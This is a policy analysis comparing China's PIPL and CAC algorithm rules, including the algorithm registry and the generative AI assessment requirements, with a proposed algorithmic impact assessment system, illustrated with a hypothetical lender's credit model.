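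The same article calls for impact assessment that gives equal weight to legality and necessity, but its abstract does not define the two tests. In their ordinary legal sense, legality would concern whether the lender may use an applicant's district at all, and necessity whether it could predict repayment about as well without it. If dropping the district barely increased the lender's losses, its use would fail the necessity test even where no rule prohibited it, and an assessor would have grounds to demand a change to a lawful model. In 2024, three years after proposing the assessment system, Zhang still counted missing governance tools and hard-to-apply provisions among the weaknesses of China's fairness rules.

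## How China's assessment duties compare with the proposal

China has adopted two sets of assessment duties since Zhang's article appeared. The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) requires organisations to assess automated decision-making before using it. Rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, require companies to assess algorithms that choose or generate what the public sees online. A lender's credit model falls mainly under the PIPL, while a public chatbot on the lender's website also falls under the CAC's rules.

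There is no evidence that the article influenced either set of duties. Legislators had published a first draft of the PIPL in October 2020, some months before the article. DigiChina, a project at Stanford University, translated the draft into English (*Translation*, 2020). The draft already required a risk assessment before automated decision-making. The final law kept this requirement but renamed the assessment a personal information protection impact assessment.

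### The duty in the PIPL

In the National People's Congress's official English text, Article 73 of the *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) defines automated decision-making as using computer programs to analyse and evaluate people's behaviour, interests, or economic, health or credit status, and making decisions. This wording closely describes credit scoring.

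Article 24 requires organisations to make automated decisions transparently, ensure fair and impartial results, and not treat people unreasonably differently in price or other terms. If they use automated decisions to send people information or marketing, they must also offer an option that ignores personal characteristics or an easy way to refuse. If a decision may significantly affect someone's rights and interests, that person can ask for an explanation and can refuse a decision made only by automated means. As worded, the right to an explanation does not depend on full automation, so it avoids part of the weakness that Zhang had criticised in the GDPR. An Jincheng still finds Article 24 too general and abstract, with key questions left open.

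The duty to assess comes from Article 55. An organisation must carry out an assessment in advance if it:

- processes sensitive personal information
- uses personal information for automated decision-making
- entrusts personal information to another party, provides it to one, or makes it public
- sends personal information abroad
- processes personal information in another way that may significantly affect individuals

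A lender will often meet several of these conditions because the law classifies financial account data as sensitive. The law sets no minimum size or level of risk for automated decisions, so a film service that profiles its users must also do an assessment.

Article 56 requires the assessment to cover whether the purposes and means are legitimate, justified and necessary, the effects on individuals' rights and the security risks, and whether the safeguards are lawful, effective and proportionate to the risk. The organisation must keep the report for at least three years.

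This might or might not reveal the higher error rate for rural applicants, depending on how the lender reads these questions. Article 24 requires fair results, so a careful assessor could hardly call the lender's methods legitimate without testing whether their results are fair. But Article 56 does not mention groups or error rates, and a lender could answer the question about effects with a paragraph on what happens to an individual applicant. Under rules like Canada's, the lender would at least have to state whether it had compared the groups.

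The law also requires the assessment "in advance" but sets no schedule for repeating it after launch. Article 54 adds regular compliance audits, and detailed CAC measures on these took effect in May 2025, with stricter demands on organisations that handle the data of more than 10 million people. An audit would catch a lender that had ignored the law but would be less likely to catch a model that became less accurate as the lender's customers changed.

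Soon after the law passed, Du Guodong wrote in China Justice Observer's *How Does China Address Platform Accountability in Algorithmic Decision-Making?* (2021) that the law also did not clarify when platforms must start an assessment, whether they must publish the report, or how they would be liable for damage. The criticism about publication is the strongest, because Article 55 at least names automated decision-making as a trigger and Article 69 contains a general rule on liability.

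### The CAC's rules and the algorithm registry

The CAC's rules have a different origin. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) attributes them to the Communist Party's worry that news apps such as Toutiao, which used algorithms to choose stories, were weakening its control over what people read. Other concerns came later. In 2020, a widely read magazine article described how delivery platforms' algorithms endangered couriers, and within a year officials had drafted provisions on scheduling workers.

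The resulting rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), the rules cover algorithms that generate content, personalise it, rank it, filter searches or dispatch work. Every provider must regularly review its models, data and results, and must not design models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. A provider whose service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" must also complete a security assessment and file an entry in the algorithm registry.

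Within 10 working days of starting the service, the provider submits its name, the type of algorithm and its field of use, a self-assessment report, and the text it intends to publish. If the filing is complete, the CAC has 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the provider must display. The provider has 10 working days to report later changes.

The regulator does not publish most of the file. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, inferred some of its contents from screenshots in the registry's user manual. Companies had to name their training datasets, give the sources of the data, say whether the algorithm used biometric or other personal information, and upload the self-assessment as a separate document. They apparently did not have to submit their code.

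Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, found that the CAC now has separate self-assessment templates for seven types of algorithm. The templates for recommendation and ranking focus on bias, manipulation and users' autonomy, while those for generative AI focus on national security, misinformation and harmful output. Separate templates are one way to fit the assessment to the setting, as Zhang proposed, although the categories are based more on what the algorithm does than on how badly it could hurt someone.

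New York City may have provided one model for China's registry, though a direct link is unproven. The city compiled a directory of algorithmic tools its agencies used, and Sheehan lists its transparency requirements among the foreign ideas that Chinese academics, journalists and companies studied and adapted. Unlike New York's directory, which covered the city's own agencies, China's registry lists mainly companies' tools.

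### Generative AI

The 2023 interim measures on generative AI extended the security assessment and the filing duty to generative services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) explains that the measures apply to services offered to the public, not to internal research and use. They would therefore not cover a bank that used a language model only to help its own analysts.

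The technical requirements of February 2024 made the assessment more concrete. A company must have people check a random sample of at least 4,000 items from its training data, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. It must also ask the model at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must pass. The risks include discriminatory content, such as content that discriminates by region. A lender's chatbot could fail for insulting people from a poor province, but the test would not show whether the lender's credit model wrongly refused them loans.

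Pi and colleagues report that a 2025 national standard has since formalised these non-binding requirements and become the practical benchmark for registering large models. Developers also submit their test questions and lists of blocked keywords, and local CAC offices consult them and test the models. Pi and colleagues find no explicit legal basis for this step.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an overview from October, lists the recommendation rules and the generative AI measures as still in force. It also lists a duty to label AI-generated content, which has applied since September 2025. China had not passed a comprehensive AI law by then.

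### Is filing a form of approval?

Pi and colleagues call the registry a system of "pre-market approval". The term describes the filing of large models well, and some app stores refuse new apps without a registration number. But practice has become stricter than the 2022 rules, which fit the term less well because they allow a provider to file after launch and require the CAC to issue a number once the file is complete.

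In *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, a study of the filing duty, Liu Tianlong (2025) would treat filing as an administrative fact, roughly a record that does not itself grant or remove a right. If filing is only a record, a company may struggle to challenge a refusal in court, even when the refusal keeps its product off the market. Liu also finds that the limits of what companies must file are unclear and that there is no proper mechanism for disclosure.

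### How they compare with Zhang's design

| | Zhang's proposal | PIPL | CAC rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Algorithms with social power; the abstract sets no threshold | Companies and state bodies that use personal information for automated decisions | Mainly companies with services that can influence or mobilise the public |
| Harm assessed | Several dimensions of impact, depending on the setting | Effects on individuals' rights, and security risks | Harmful content and public order, plus some harms to users and workers |
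| Who checks | Insiders and outsiders together | The organisation; regulators can inspect it or order an outside audit | The company, then the CAC |
| What is published | Enough for reasonable transparency | No duty to publish the assessment | A short summary |
| After a bad result | Accountability; the abstract names no penalty | Safeguards in proportion to the risk; penalties for breaking the law | Correction by a deadline, and possibly no filing number |

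Canada's directive applies to the government, not companies, while China's registry applies mostly to companies. AGORA's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the recommendation rules as applying primarily to the private sector. A Chinese benefits office that used a model to refuse applicants would probably not need to register it.

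The PIPL narrows this contrast. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2021) of the final law, the PIPL applies to state bodies unless its section on them provides otherwise. That section contains no exemption from Article 55, so the benefits office would have to assess its model, but it could leave applicants uninformed if telling them would impede its statutory duties. If the office skipped the assessment, a higher authority or the regulator would order it to correct this, and the officials responsible would be disciplined. These penalties are in a separate provision from the fines for companies.

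China also has little law written for automated administrative decisions. Wang reports in *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison* that no national legislation defines them. Zhang Qingbo would limit which decisions agencies may automate and require them to show that automation is necessary. The PIPL's only comparable limit is its general rule that agencies stay within their powers and process no more personal information than they need.

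The credit model shows a gap in the duties on companies. It decides on loans and does not spread information, so it would probably stay outside the registry even if it scored millions of people. The lender's chatbot would be registered, although a wrong answer from it might do much less damage. If Zhang's concern is algorithms' power over people's lives, influence on public opinion is a poor test of which ones need outside review.

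The CAC's rules protect people against some harms that have little to do with public opinion. They prohibit unreasonable price discrimination and require platforms to protect couriers' pay and rest. An earlier draft would also have banned "discriminatory or biased user tags", but the drafters removed those words from the final version, according to DigiChina's summary of the changes. Sheehan and Du contrast the registry with model cards, short documents in which developers often compare a model's performance for different demographic groups. China's registry emphasises security, and the public has no role in judging bias. The newer templates that Pi and colleagues describe cover bias for some algorithms, so the contrast is now somewhat weaker.

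### Checking and publishing

Neither set of duties creates the joint assessment that Zhang recommends, though the PIPL comes close for the largest platforms. Article 58 requires them to set up an independent body, made up mostly of outside members, to supervise how they protect personal information. The article does not require this body to review algorithmic assessments, though it would be well suited to the task. For other companies, an outside check depends on the regulator, which can inspect records and premises and, where it finds a relatively high risk, require the company to hire a professional auditor. Because the company hires the auditor, the auditor may have the same reason to be lenient that Selbst worries about.

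The CAC sees far more files than an auditor would. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations in the registry by November 2025, of which about 87 per cent were for generative AI. They doubt whether officials can fully verify such detailed submissions. Sheehan and Du cite a report of an earlier meeting at which employees of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials. The registry may still be useful to a regulator with limited expertise, because officials can learn from it what they do not know and whom to ask.

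The public learns very little from either system. The PIPL does not require anyone to publish an impact assessment, although large platforms must issue regular reports on their protection of personal information. The CAC publishes registry entries in batches of Word documents, with no search function. According to one of the first entries, the algorithm for the "hot search" list on the social network Weibo adds up search, discussion and sharing popularity and multiplies the total by an interaction rate. Sheehan and Du observe that an outsider could almost have guessed this. The entries give an algorithm's purpose but not the risks its owner found, so they do not meet even Xu's modest standard of transparency.

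By contrast, Britain's register covers central government and publishes departments' accounts of their impact assessments and of what they did to reduce risks, in a searchable database. But Pi and colleagues find that no regulator reviews the entries and that a department can use an unregistered tool without formal consequences. Zhang's proposal needs both a regulator that sees the detailed reports, as in China, and reports that the public can read, as in Britain.

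### Consequences and incentives

Unlike Canada's questionnaire, a PIPL assessment produces no grade. The lender decides what protection is proportionate to the risk, and nothing in Articles 55 and 56 automatically stops it from launching a model with a poor assessment. The CAC's rules provide for a graded system based on influence over public opinion, type of content, number of users, importance of the data and interference with users' behaviour. These criteria do not include how serious a wrong decision would be for the person affected.

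Under the PIPL, fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover apply only in serious cases. Otherwise the regulator orders the company to correct the violation, and can fine it up to 1 million yuan if it refuses. Suppose again that repairing the credit model costs 2 million yuan. If the lender hides the fault and waits for an order to repair it, it pays the same 2 million, but later and only if someone discovers the fault. So in an ordinary case, the fine gives the lender no reason to report or repair the fault early.

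In a serious case with the maximum fixed fine, hiding the fault could cost the lender 52 million, and acting early would be cheaper if the chance of discovery was above about 4 per cent. The lender would have to guess in advance whether its case would count as serious. The regulator can also confiscate illegal gains and suspend the service, which may worry a lender more than an ordinary fine.

Civil liability gives the lender a better reason to be careful. Under Article 69, an organisation that infringes someone's personal information rights has to pay damages unless it can prove it was not at fault. A dated assessment that found a problem, followed by a repair, would help the lender prove this. Without an assessment, it would be harder to prove. Article 70 lets public prosecutors and designated consumer organisations sue when a violation affects many people. This might help farmers who were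 refused loans and whose individual losses are too small for a lawsuit, but someone would first have to discover the pattern in the refusals.

The 2022 rules are much weaker on this point. A company that obtains a filing number with false materials can lose it, and in serious cases faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Shenzhen has offered subsidies of up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, ten times the maximum fine. The subsidy encourages companies to register but does not reward them for being candid in their filings.

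### What Chinese analysts would change

Jia Kai argues that regulators should want assessments because they cover how a company builds and uses a system and call for adjustments along the way, while ordinary regulation responds to harmful results. This approach suits algorithms because their risks depend on the setting, their workings are hard to explain, and their harms show up as probabilities across many cases. The lender's rural error rate is an example. Jia says the purposes of assessment are to record what people learn about governing algorithms and to let them intervene quickly.

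Jia compares three ways to organise impact assessment. The first copies environmental impact assessment, with wide public participation and a comparison of alternatives, but it is slow and full publication may expose trade secrets. The second follows the EU's data protection review, which relies on cooperation between company and regulator and does not require publication. However, the regulator may come to serve the companies it supervises. The third is a checklist, like Canada's questionnaire, which is easy to start with but may miss new problems and turn learning into form-filling.

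The 2024 requirements for generative AI resemble the checklist. Jia defends the use of a checklist because regulators may learn little from self-assessment without guidance, especially if they and the companies are unaware of the same risks. But assessors mark each item as met, not met or not applicable, and Jia considers it unsettled how to use these results. It is also unsettled how assessment should connect with the registry and the grading of algorithms, and how to judge the quality of self-assessments and outside assessments.

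Wang Yuxiao and colleagues complain that assessment is too broad, which applies well to Article 55, since it gives a film service and a lender the same basic duty. They would also focus assessment on the stage at which an organisation applies an algorithm. This would suit the credit model better than the generative AI requirements do, because most of the model's possible harm depends on where the lender sets the cut-off and what happens to people below it.

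Companies have also joined the discussion. In April 2026, the Alibaba Research Institute published an article by Fu Hongyu, who directs its AI governance centre, on the role, models and reform of algorithmic impact assessment. In a July press report, Cai Ding (2026), *阿里研究院人工智能治理中心主任傅宏宇*, Fu praises China's "agile governance" more broadly, in which regulators set clear limits for services as well as models, and standards bodies quickly absorb the best practices of industry. Fu also wants safety measures from data collection to deployment, with feedback from the public. Standards are easier to update than laws, which matters when models change every few months. They also give companies such as Alibaba, whose algorithms were in the registry's first batch, a say in the tests they will have to pass.
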